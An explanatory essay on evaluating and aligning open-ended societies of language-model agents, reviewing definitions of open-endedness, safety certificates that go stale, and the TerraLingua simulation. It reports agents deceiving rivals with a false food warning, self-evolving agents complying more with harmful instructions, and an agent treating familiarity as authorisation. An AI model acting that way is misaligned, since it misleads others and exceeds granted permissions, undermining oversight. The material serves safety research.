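# Open-ended societies of language-model agents: how they could be evaluated and aligned

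## What an open-ended agent society is, and why some researchers want one

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. On its own, it responds to a prompt and stops. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop with memory and the ability to act, so that it can pursue tasks over many steps. At each step, a program describes the current situation to the model, the model outputs an action, and the program carries it out and stores the result in memory, which shapes the next step. Ding, He and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual to Society*, list the usual additions to the model: a store of past events, a planning component that splits a large task into smaller ones, and access to outside tools.

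An agent society is a population of LLM agents that interact over time in a shared environment. Some already exist outside the laboratory. On Moltbook, a social network that became widely known in late January 2026, AI agents post and comment while humans only watch. About 200,000 verified agents have joined it, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*. Meta bought the network in March.

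A society of this kind is open-ended if it keeps producing artifacts that are novel and learnable to an observer. An artifact can be anything observable, such as a text, tool, rule, strategy or behavior. Requiring artifacts to be learnable excludes random noise, which never repeats but gives an observer nothing to learn.

Evaluation means finding out what an AI system does and how well. Researchers mostly do it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Social alignment is the degree to which the conduct of a whole agent society, not just of each agent, accords with human values and norms. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a society should behave. The whole society needs a separate term because groups of agents can settle on norms without human help, as City St George's describes in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without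 human help*, and inspecting one agent alone would not reveal those norms.

### Two villages

A static sandbox is a closed test environment with predefined tasks, fixed rules and fixed metrics. An example would be a village of 25 agents with a café, a shop and a park. The designers tell one agent to hold a party at the café at five o'clock on 14 February, and they score the village by how many agents turn up on time. The map, the objects and each agent's job stay fixed. A sandbox like this is useful because anyone can rerun it with a different model and compare the results. If one model reliably brings five guests and another reliably brings twelve, the second is better at organising parties.

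Suppose the agents can now change the rules, the tools and the jobs. The agent that runs the café introduces a booking rule. Another agent writes a small program that grabs bookings and trades them for favours. After complaints, the village creates the job of booking officer, and the officer soon decides who may use the café at all. This is co-evolution, in which changes in agents or their environment alter the conditions under which the others change.

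By March the designers can still count party guests, but they no longer know how to interpret the count. A low number could mean that the agents failed to coordinate, that the booking officer turned guests away, or that agents now socialize in the park. A second run with the same model may never produce a booking officer, which leaves little to compare between the two runs. Every agent may also be polite, honest and obedient to local rules while those rules exclude newcomers.

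### From artificial life to Smallville

The ambition to build such worlds predates language models and comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the workings of living systems in software and other artificial media. In Tierra, a simulation Thomas Ray described in 1991, small programs copied themselves and competed for computing time. Parasites emerged that exploited other programs' computing power, as *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) recounts. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Tierra and a similar system, Avida, produced a rich diversity of organisms at first, but the novelty eventually petered out, whereas the Earth's biosphere seems to have generated new forms for some four billion years. Artificial life researchers have since been asking what the simulations lack.

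They have not agreed on what would count as success. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, report that no single simple test exists, and they offer a provisional list of four things that a system might generate without end:

- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions;
- improvements in the capacity to evolve;
- major transitions, in which entities merge into larger wholes that reproduce as units;
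- new meanings, as when the tags that people attach to web services take on new senses in new combinations.

The paper concedes that the word "interesting" makes the first item vague and subjective, but it also shows why the word is needed. One of the systems it reviews, by Hintze, produces new entities forever, but they are statistically all much the same. An agent society that writes a million different greetings would have the same defect.

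Someone or something therefore has to judge what is new. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a model trained on images and text for this. The method searches for simulations that keep producing images unlike all their earlier ones, as that model represents them, so the choice of model determines what counts as new.

Packard and colleagues also cite Rasmussen and Sibani's distinction between exploration in machine learning, which searches a fixed-size space of possibilities, and evolutionary expansion, which enlarges that space. The distinction fits the two villages closely. In the party village, agents can find better or worse ways to fill a café. In the other village, they can create a job that was not on any list, and a designer who collects statistics only on the original jobs will miss it.

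Novelty search brought the idea from artificial life into machine learning. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, started from the problem of deception, where pursuing an objective prevents a search from reaching it. For example, if a robot in a maze is scored on how close it gets to the exit, and a dead end lies right beside the exit, the robot gets stuck there because every way out at first leads further away. Novelty search drops the score and rewards behaviour that differs from what has already been tried. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, reported that it significantly outperformed objective-guided search in maze navigation and two-legged walking tasks. They concluded that *some* problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective. This is a good reason to distrust a fixed target as a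 guide for search, but a weaker reason to distrust it as a measure of success, since Lehman and Stanley themselves judged novelty search by whether the robot got out of the maze.

The village above borrows from Smallville, the simulated town that made LLM agent societies widely known. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled it with 25 agents that ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, and gave each agent one paragraph of biography. Every agent kept a "memory stream", a running list of what it had perceived. Since the full list would not fit into the model's input, the program scored each memory before each decision:

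score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scored each memory on recency, importance and relevance. It multiplied the recency score by 0.995 for every game hour since it had last retrieved the memory. The language model rated the event's importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measured how close the memory's meaning was to the current situation. The program scaled all three scores from 0 to 1 and gave the model the top-scoring memories. Two or three times a day, when enough important events had accumulated, the model drew general conclusions from recent memories and stored them as new memories. It used both kinds of memory to plan.

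The authors then gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two game days the invitation spread from agent to agent, another agent helped to decorate the café and invited the one she had a crush on, and five agents arrived at five o'clock. Nobody scripted those steps, although the authors had planted the crush along with the party. (They add a caution about such descriptions: verbs like "invite" are a shorthand and do not imply that the agents have human-like agency.)

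Smallville is open-ended in its agents' conversations but in almost nothing else. An agent could turn off a burning stove or empty a refrigerator, but the researchers had built the town by hand and written the agents' occupations. The simulation also covered just two game days, which left little time for an institution to form, let alone decay.

### The position of Chen and colleagues

*Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) argues for more open-ended simulations, calling static, task-specific benchmarks "fundamentally inadequate" for modelling the complexity of real societies. The argument is roughly that members of a real society change their institutions and are changed by them in turn, but a test with predefined tasks and fixed rules prevents this feedback. Such a test will therefore seldom show coalitions forming, values being renegotiated, institutions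 breaking down or a culture drifting, and the designer's rules will limit any such changes that do appear. Researchers who tune agents to these tests risk building brittle systems that work only in toy domains.

The claim about the missing loop is close to true by definition, and Smallville illustrates it. The claim about brittleness is empirical and needs a comparison between agents developed in fixed worlds and agents developed in changing ones. The closest the paper comes is a one-line description of Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, as reaching exploration milestones faster than agents with fixed tasks, but Voyager is not a society. There is also a gap between the two uses of a sandbox, since an examiner can learn something about a driver from a test that does not reproduce city traffic. The paper's appendix on metrics takes a milder position than its abstract,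 proposing measures of exploration, innovation and stability, among others, as a complement to task-based evaluation.

Chen and colleagues organise their alternative around three pillars:

- *Dynamic scenario evolution* means that the environment changes continuously, through what the agents do and through outside inputs. In the village, a flood or a rise in the price of coffee would be an outside input. The authors complain that current systems mostly adjust predefined rules or alter the surface of the world.
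- *Agent–environment co-evolution* means that agents reshape their surroundings and the new surroundings reshape the agents, as the booking rule did. One of their examples is TwinMarket, a simulated financial market in which the decisions of individual traders add up to market movements.
- *Generative agent architectures* are the machinery inside each agent. A short loop runs from perception through reasoning, action and communication to feedback, and a slower process changes the agent's habits and its role. The authors want agents that invent new categories of behaviour, beyond refining the ones they have.

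The first pillar already includes changes that agents cause, so it overlaps with the second, and the third describes a component while the other two describe processes. A later survey, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, instead sorts the field into progressive stages, according to how far a system has shed the constraints that its human designers built in. The first stage covers agents that adapt to one another as rivals, collaborators or parts of an organisation. Chen and colleagues discuss such adaptation but have no pillar for it.

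The most contentious part of the position is that designers should treat unpredictability as an objective. Chen and colleagues write that "unpredictability is not a flaw to be controlled but a feature to be embraced," and cite two 2024 reviews of multi-agent systems to argue that it allows complex behaviour and new forms of cooperation to emerge. That may well be so, but it also allows new forms of collusion to emerge, and their argument gives no reason to expect the good outcomes rather than the bad ones. The same roadmap includes continuous safety monitoring, fairness audits and ethical safeguards, but it does not specify what should happen when a safeguard conflicts with an interesting development. Critics can reply that safety has to come first.

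They also forecast that, within the next decade, open-ended co-evolutionary simulations will become the leading testbed for adaptive AI and overtake static benchmarks. They give no probability and no criterion for "leading", so the forecast will be hard to score in 2035.

*Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* is a review and position paper with no new experiment, so its evidence all comes from other people's work. Its overview table lists fourteen frameworks, including a web-browsing agent, a driving simulator and a statistical method from 2013, years before large language models. The table therefore contains less information about agent societies than its length suggests. Chen and colleagues posted three versions of the paper within a week, and the latest, from 21 October 2025, is listed as "Preprint; feedback welcome".

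Their criticism of current practice applies to at least one prominent case, *SimWorld*, a simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 5. It offers what its abstract calls open-ended world simulation and can generate new surroundings from written descriptions, but the tasks in its demonstration are navigation and food delivery. Because those tasks are fixed, SimWorld is still mostly a sandbox for the purpose of evaluation.

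### Three aims that pull apart

This position is hard to judge partly because it serves three purposes at once, and a society that is good for one can be useless for another.

One purpose is to model human societies. Ding and colleagues point out that research with human participants is expensive, hard to scale and ethically delicate. Agents that respond as people do could stand in for them. These simulations are judged by how closely they resemble human societies. If the village invents a booking officer, a social scientist needs to know whether people in the same position would have done so, and an invention that no human community would produce counts as an error. Chen and colleagues apply this standard when they criticize static sandboxes for failing to capture real societies, but abandon it when they describe social simulation as "emergence, not reproduction".

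Another purpose is to produce more adaptive AI. According to *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, an agent that improves on its own against fixed tasks and fixed feedback is soon limited by them. A world that keeps presenting new problems might help it improve further. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues pursue a version of this with several agents that search together for solutions to open-ended problems, with fewer hard-coded rules about how to explore. For this purpose, the agents need to gain new abilities but do not need to resemble people. A static benchmark is a reasonable way to test for those abilities.

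Some researchers want agent societies so they can test AI ecosystems before deployment. In *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), the technology company Cognizant hopes that the early social dynamics in its TerraLingua experiments will help organisations understand how large networks of agents may behave before anyone puts them to work. The agents in such a simulation are themselves the object of study, not stand-ins for people, and the simulation should be judged by whether it predicts what the deployed system will do. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reports on a startup that ran five simulated societies, each controlled by a different model. The society run by xAI's Grok recorded 180 crimes and died out within four days. With only one society per model, however, we can't tell whether the differences between them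 came from the models or from chance.

Which kinds of unpredictability are welcome depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants more capable agents can welcome almost any novelty that proves useful. Someone who models people wants only surprising behavior that people would also show. A safety tester wants surprises to appear during the simulation rather than afterwards. Open-endedness causes the most trouble for safety testing, because a society that can rewrite its own rules during a test can keep rewriting them after the test ends.

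## A formal definition of open-endedness, and why one safety test is not enough

How long a safety test stays informative depends on how well the tester can predict what the society will do afterwards. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also define open-endedness in terms of prediction in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, so an argument about testing can start from their definition. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make such an argument in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, claiming that any safety certificate for an open-ended system will eventually stop being valid. A revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 as *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Their practical conclusion holds up well, but their formal argument for it has several gaps.

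### Novelty and learnability

The definition involves a system that produces artifacts one after another and an observer who tries to predict them. The observer keeps a model of the system and updates it with each new artifact. A loss function scores how badly a prediction misses. Write loss(t, T) for the score on artifact number T when the observer has seen only the first t artifacts, and E[ ] for the average over chance, which a researcher could estimate by running many identical copies of the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both of these conditions:

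- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[loss(t, T′)] > E[loss(t, T)].
- *Learnability*: whenever t < t′ < T, E[loss(t′, T)] < E[loss(t, T)].

Novelty requires that, for an observer who stops watching at time t, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability requires that an observer who watches for longer predicts the same future artifact better. Sheth and colleagues state the same two conditions in their own notation.

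Suppose the artifacts are the numbers 10, 20 and 30, and the observer always guesses that a future number will equal the last one it saw. The loss is the gap between the guess and the actual number. An observer who has seen only 10 misses 20 by 10 and 30 by 20, so the later number is harder to predict, as novelty requires. An observer who has also seen 20 misses 30 by only 10, as learnability requires. Both conditions continue to hold if the sequence keeps rising by 10 forever.

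A program that counts in tens therefore qualifies as open-ended, but only for an observer who never notices the pattern. An observer who works out the rule can predict every later number exactly, so the program is not open-ended for them.

Suppose the same observer watches rolls of a fair die. Two rolls differ by 1.94 on average, whether they are neighbours or a thousand rolls apart. Later rolls are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so novelty fails. A longer history doesn't help this observer predict them, so learnability fails too. An observer who tallied the rolls would learn the die's odds, but novelty would still fail because no roll would be harder to predict than another. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television showing static. They also describe a television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. It can keep surprising the viewer, but it is not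 learnable because the old channels carry no information about the next one.

An earlier definition had no such filter. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) requires only that a process keep producing things the observer considers new. An observer who counts each pattern of static as new would therefore have to call static open-ended.

Taken literally, learnability is too strict for real observers. Every additional artifact must improve the prediction of every future one, so a single uninformative day in the village would violate the condition. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, under which the probability that the loss rises must only stay below some small δ. They also define open-endedness in terms of compression, where later artifacts take more bits to encode, but a longer history lets the observer encode them in fewer. They conjecture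 that this definition is equivalent to the one based on loss under appropriate conditions.

### Who is watching

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds none of them new. A student of engineering finds them both new and instructive, so of the three, the system is open-ended only for the student. Programs that learn the board game Go by playing against themselves are a real example. Their strategies surprised expert players, who then improved by studying them. An oracle who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in these strategies, and an average player would eventually stop learning from them.

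Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the time horizon and the observer's memory. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept acquiring new skills until novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended over that horizon. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will stop finding them learnable once they forget the earlier ones. A language model that has learned a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset.

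In the village with the booking officer, what a test can find depends on the choice of observer. Hughes and colleagues define "interestingness" entirely through the loss function, since the loss determines which features the observer tries to predict. If the designers' loss covers only the number of party guests, they will see the booking officer's effect only as odd attendance figures. An auditor whose loss covers who may enter the café would notice the officer quickly. The designers and the auditor could disagree about whether the village is open-ended, and each could be right relative to their own loss.

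Although the definition depends on an observer, the claim becomes measurable once someone fixes that observer, because one can then check how well the chosen people or model predict the system. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the loss without knowledge of the system, because otherwise it could discard the artifacts and be surprised by its own inventions. Developers can apply the definition to their own work. *ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, does so in an appendix. However, developers could pick an observer that favors their system.

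Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, have a different complaint. An agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without gaining any information that improves its performance. Their alternative concerns bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an uncertain reward, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn it:

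B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; A) is the amount of information the chosen action carries about them. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time. An environment with a fixed, finite set of actions cannot be open-ended. Naming one action out of 1,000, for example, takes at most about ten bits, so the useful information can't exceed that however long the agent plays. Even an environment with infinitely many slot machines is not open-ended if their payoffs are independent and identically distributed, because the bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

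Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that meets the definition of open-endedness. It has an endless list of switches with unknown values, most of them negative, and the agent may turn on any finite number of them. The environment qualifies because there is always another switch worth learning about.

This definition is better for someone who wants more capable agents. It is less useful to a safety tester, because a village can become dangerous without its agents getting better at anything. The tester's problem is prediction, which the definition in terms of an observer addresses directly.

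### From surprise to risk

Sheth and colleagues define safety as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks, even when the system's artifacts are new. Many other definitions treat a safety failure as a departure from intended behaviour, but nobody can write down in advance the intended behaviour of a system that keeps inventing. Their example is a system that produces scientific discoveries. Nobody can foresee at the start which discoveries it will make, and one of them might be the recipe for a dangerous virus.

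In the formal argument, Rₜ is the observer's estimate at time t of an artifact's risk. A certificate fails if the risk later on is higher than the risk at certification, with both estimated at time t. Sheth and colleagues state a parallel condition for alignment, and they concede that it does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

They should make the same concession about safety certificates. The counting program surprises its naive observer forever without hurting anyone. Inferring harm from novelty requires the further assumption that the system can produce harmful artifacts and eventually will. This is plausible for a system that designs viruses but less so for one that designs hats. Hughes and colleagues also warn that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". They cite other researchers' discovery of strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a self-taught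 Go program, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Without guaranteed coverage, an open-ended society might never produce anything dangerous, or it might leave a simple weakness unexplored until an outsider exploits it.

We can also know whether a system will be harmful without knowing what it will produce. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but everyone can predict that it will be legal, because the software accepts only legal moves. Similarly, if the village runs on a computer with no outside connection, and the isolation holds, its agents will not email strangers, however inventive they become.

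Another problem is that the condition for failure can hold even when both estimates are made on the same date. Suppose the village's designers accept a 1% chance of harm per week. In February they estimate the chance at 0.5% for the current week and 5% for a week in June. The later risk is too high, so the condition holds, but the designers knew this in February and could have issued a certificate that expired in May. Sheth and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the system passes its tests and keeps evolving, and the old result goes out of date without anyone noticing. To express that, the condition needs either a wrong estimate or a later one. The designers might put June's risk at 0.5% in February when it is really 5%, or they might revise their estimate to 5% in May, when the booking officer is in charge. Novelty makes errors in the estimates more likely, although a poor forecast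 can overstate a risk as easily as understate it.

The step from novelty to unpredictability contains a mathematical slip as well. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower loss on an artifact means that the observer gave it a higher probability. This is true of cross-entropy, a common loss for language models, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability. They then carry the relation over to averages, and conclude that a higher expected loss means a lower expected probability. It doesn't, as two invented artifacts show:

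| Artifact | Probability the observer gave to what happened | Mean loss | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.5 in every run | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Later | 0.99 in 60% of runs, 0.01 in 40% | 1.85 | 0.60 |

The later artifact has a higher mean loss and also a higher mean probability. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61, while a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of only 0.01, so events the observer thought nearly impossible dominate the average loss. An easy fix is to state the claim in terms of loss instead of average probability. Loss is also the better measure for a safety tester, because an observer who is usually right but in four runs out of ten sees something it had almost ruled out is in a worse position than one who treats every outcome as a coin toss.

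Other researchers have tried to prove something stronger by adding assumptions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that no agent society can evolve continuously, run in complete isolation and stay safe all at once. They represent human safety standards as an ideal distribution of outputs, π*, and the society at round t by its agents' parameters, Θₜ. In every round the agents retrain only on text from the society itself. Since nothing about π* can enter this closed loop after the start, a standard theorem of information theory gives:

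I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

The inequality means that the parameters can never gain information about the standard. This follows from the society's isolation, regardless of whether the agents produce anything novel. The inequality alone does not show that safety decays, because the information could stay constant, as it does if the parameters never change. To explain why safety would decay, Wang and colleagues add that a finite sample of text will miss some regions of behaviour, and that retraining on the sample gives the agents no direct signal to preserve what it missed. This mechanism is plausible for societies that retrain on their own output, but a single human correction breaks the isolation that the inequality requires.

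In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves and concludes that no algorithm can determine whether certified safety will survive the next modification. Under this 1953 theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular change to a particular program is harmless.

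### What a test covers, and when to repeat it

The case against relying on one test does not depend on the formal definition. A test covers only the behaviour it sampled, and Gumbau Mezquita also points out that a system can pass every finite test and still fail just outside the tested region. This is true even of a system that never changes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how a model might respond safely in a small beta test, then reveal dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. They offer a partial remedy for fixed models, which is to estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, track how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extrapolate to up to a thousand times more queries than they tested.

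Extrapolation like this relies on the system staying the same. Suppose the designers run the first week of the village 300 times, independently, and see no harm. They can then say with 95% confidence that the chance of harm in a first week is below 1%. If the booking officer appears in the third week, the bound does not apply to what happens after that.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states the problem more clearly than Sheth and colleagues do: a guarantee verified at time t applies only to the system as it was then, Wₜ, while the system in use may already have become Wₜ₊ₖ. Even a perfectly predictable change would put the system outside the guarantee, although the designers could then plan for it.

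Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured how quickly a safety score can become outdated. Their agents kept the same underlying model but stored short lessons from harmless past tasks and consulted the three most relevant lessons at each step. The researchers then recorded how often the agents carried out harmful instructions. On BrowserART, a set of harmful web-browsing tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven models they tested got worse on all three benchmarks.

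A longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions. The agents had learned from the lessons how to get things done, but very little about when to refuse.

These were single agents, not societies, and GPT-4o did the scoring, although its scores correlated strongly with human labels. The researchers did not show that the agents were open-ended for any observer, which in a way makes the result more worrying, because an ordinary store of memories was enough to make the original score unreliable. They also retested agents in a simulated household every 20 steps. Compliance with harmful instructions rose sharply early on and then stayed high. A single test before the agents started learning would have missed this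 rise, but a second test soon after they started would have caught much of it.

In a learnable society, what the tester saw in earlier rounds of such retesting improves the forecast of later ones, at least for the features that the loss covers. If a society instead behaved like the television with arbitrary channels, each test would describe only the moment when it was run. Even in a learnable society, the tester's forecasts may never become exact. In the counting example, an observer who looks at every number still misses the next one by 10, and an observer who looks at every fifth number is wrong by as much as 50 just before looking again. The interval between tests therefore limits how wrong this observer can be, but no amount of past testing brings the error to zero.

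The tester should update the forecasts between rounds but keep the scale used to score them the same. If one LLM judge (a language model that scores another system's output) rates the village in February and a newer judge rates it in June, the scores could differ because the village changed or because the judge did. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists evaluation by a changing judge as an unsolved problem, including how independent the judge has to be from the system it judges.

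However, a fixed scale misses some failures. The same paper describes an agent that earns repeated rewards for trusting a familiar collaborator and gradually comes to treat familiarity as authorisation, even though the formal permissions never change. If the February test checked only those permissions, the agent would still pass it in June. Testers therefore need to keep the old tests for comparison and add new ones for failures that nobody had thought of in February.

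A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends keeping it current by comparing each new version of the system with the previous one and timestamping the evidence. This suits software released in versions, but a society of agents can change without a release, for example when a booking rule becomes a custom. Its testers therefore have to decide for themselves when it has changed enough to test again.

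## How a society of agents keeps changing when its models do not

A booking rule can become a custom among agents without any change to their language model. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt, and in most agent societies the weights then stay frozen. If f is the frozen model, an agent's action at step t is f(promptₜ), apart from some randomness. Although f stays the same, the actions of all the agents at step t help determine promptₜ₊₁. The society's behaviour can therefore keep changing as long as the agents' actions keep changing their prompts.

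Because the models do not change, whatever the society learns has to be stored outside them. In the village, the café agent may have a note in its memory about guests who never turned up. The booking rule on the café door is an artifact, and it can influence agents who never met its author. If agents die and others replace them, the memories disappear but the rule stays on the door. Parents might also pass on character traits, and if food is scarce, agents whose habits bring in more of it will tend to leave more descendants.

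*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulation that combines all of these, and tests several by changing one at a time.

### One step in TerraLingua

The world is a 50 × 50 grid whose opposite edges join. It starts with 20 agents, each with 50 units of energy and a lifespan of 100 steps. They all run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized model from 2025.

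At every step, a program writes a prompt for each living agent. The prompt begins with the agent's name and the rules of the world. It then describes the agent's situation: the food, agents and artifacts within a fixed radius, any messages its neighbours have just sent, its energy and remaining time, its personality traits, the artifacts it carries, and a short note it wrote to itself in the previous step. The prompt ends with the actions the agent can currently take.

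An agent has ten possible actions. It can move, give energy to a neighbour, take energy from a neighbour or reproduce, and it can create, pick up, drop, give away, modify or destroy an artifact. The program offers only the actions that the situation permits, so an agent with no neighbours can't take energy. The agent picks one action, may broadcast a message, and rewrites its note. The program keeps at most 250 tokens of the note (a token is a word or part of a word), then carries out all the agents' choices in random order. Each agent loses one unit of energy per step, so it starves after 50 steps if it never eats, and it dies after 100 steps even if it eats well.

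Artifacts are named pieces of text, up to 500 tokens long, placed in a cell. An agent sees only the name from a distance, and the content enters its prompt when it steps onto the cell. The agent that writes an artifact decides how long it lasts, which can be forever. In one run, an agent created a "command beacon" at step 2,603 that ordered everybody to report to a location. Other agents replied with manifestos for independence, and at step 2,790 an agent created another artifact that threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so every agent alive at the time of the first order had died by then, but the quarrel continued.

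To reproduce, a single parent spends a fixed amount of energy, gives the child some more and chooses its name. The child inherits eight numerical traits, such as honesty, dominance and fertility, and most of them have a 50% chance of a small random change. These traits go into the child's prompt, so they work as instructions. Selection happens through food, without anyone scoring the agents or deciding which of them should reproduce.

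### Eight versions of one world

In the standard version, CORE, food is scarce and clustered, agents see only the current step, and the prompt adds that they have no set goal and may choose their own. The researchers ran CORE and seven variants five times each, and stopped a run after 3,000 steps or when the population died out. These are the averages for six of the eight conditions:

| Condition | Difference from CORE | Survival (steps) | Artifacts per agent | Deepest lineage |
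|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | none | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| INERT | agents can't perceive artifacts after making them | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| NO MOTIVATION | prompt contains only the rules | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| LONG MEMORY | agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| ABUNDANCE | plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |
| CREATIVE | prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 | not stated |

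A lineage is a chain of artifacts in which each one draws on an earlier one. An LLM judge reconstructed these chains from the logs.

CREATIVE societies barely outlived their founders. Their agents wrote nearly twice as many artifacts each as agents in CORE, but they neglected foraging and almost never reproduced, even though the prompt asked them to balance survival with creative expression. NO MOTIVATION societies lasted about as long as CORE societies (the gap was 80 steps, and five runs are too few to tell whether that difference is real), but they made fewer than half as many artifacts per agent. The amount of culture therefore depended heavily on a few sentences at the end of the prompt. In CORE, those sentences suggest exploring, cooperating, competing and fighting, and hint at hidden mechanics to discover, so some of the exploration and cooperation among CORE agents is due to the prompt.

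LONG MEMORY societies lasted less than half as long as CORE. *TerraLingua* attributes this to cognitive load and concludes that culture grows when agents store memory in the world, rather than when each agent remembers more. The survival figures fit this conclusion, but LONG MEMORY societies also built lineages about two and a half times as fast while they lasted, which does not fit it. They reached a depth of 200 in 755 steps, while CORE needed 1,671 steps to reach 175. The load might also not be a problem for a stronger model, but the experiment used only one model, so we can't tell.

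ABUNDANCE is better compared with LONG MEMORY than with CORE, because it differs from LONG MEMORY only in its food supply but from CORE in two ways. Plentiful food cut survival from 755 steps to 419. A society can die out even with plenty of food because every agent dies after 100 steps however much it eats, so agents have to keep reproducing. Groups in ABUNDANCE also showed more aggression and dominance than those in any other condition, which the researchers attribute to the lack of pressure to cooperate.

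Of the two remaining variants, NO PERSONALITY removed personality traits and ARTIFACT COST deducted ten units of energy per artifact. Artifacts scored 0.68 in both NO PERSONALITY and CORE on a complexity measure that combines vocabulary, compressibility, predictability and grammar, so inherited personality seems unnecessary for that kind of complexity. Deducting energy lowered the score to 0.60.

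### Why did the societies that couldn't read live longest?

The INERT societies, whose agents couldn't read any artifacts, survived a third longer than the CORE societies. This is awkward for the paper's main thesis that shared artifacts support cooperation and lasting institutions. INERT agents were the least altruistic of all and, counted individually, the most aggressive.

The researchers attribute this to lower cognitive demands on agents with less to read. I can think of no experiment in the paper that rules out two other explanations. One is that reading leads to editing, and agents can take only one action per step, so an agent that improves a survival guide can't walk towards food in the same step. The other is that agents read bad advice. One agent posted a false warning about sparse food in the south to keep competitors away. Honest advice also goes out of date, because food spoils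 or gets eaten while the note about it remains. Agents measure positions from where they stand, so a note like "Food is at (6,6)" becomes wrong as soon as someone carries it to another cell. A variant with scrambled artifacts would help separate these explanations, since it would keep the reading load but remove the advice.

INERT societies accumulated less culture than CORE societies, even though they had more time. Their deepest lineages averaged 51 artifacts, compared with 175 in CORE. Even 51 is surprisingly high, since nobody in an INERT society can read an artifact. Either ideas travelled through messages and private notes, or the judge found ancestry where there was none, in which case CORE's figure is probably inflated too. The gap is still large, and it suggests that readable artifacts help a culture build on earlier work, whether or not they help its members survive.

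### Four conditions for open-ended evolution

Artificial life researchers had asked long before LLM agents what keeps evolution going. The textbook ingredients are variation, heredity and selection. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, argues that these suffice for a limited kind of evolution, but not for one that produces a continuous stream of creative solutions. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolution must meet:

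1. Individuals must satisfy some non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals create new ways to satisfy that criterion.
3. Individuals decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals limits their size or complexity.

The second condition drives continued evolution. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees, and no designer could write an endless list of such opportunities in advance. The first condition keeps the population from degenerating into something trivial. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, treat the strictness of that condition as a way to control evolution's speed and open-endedness.

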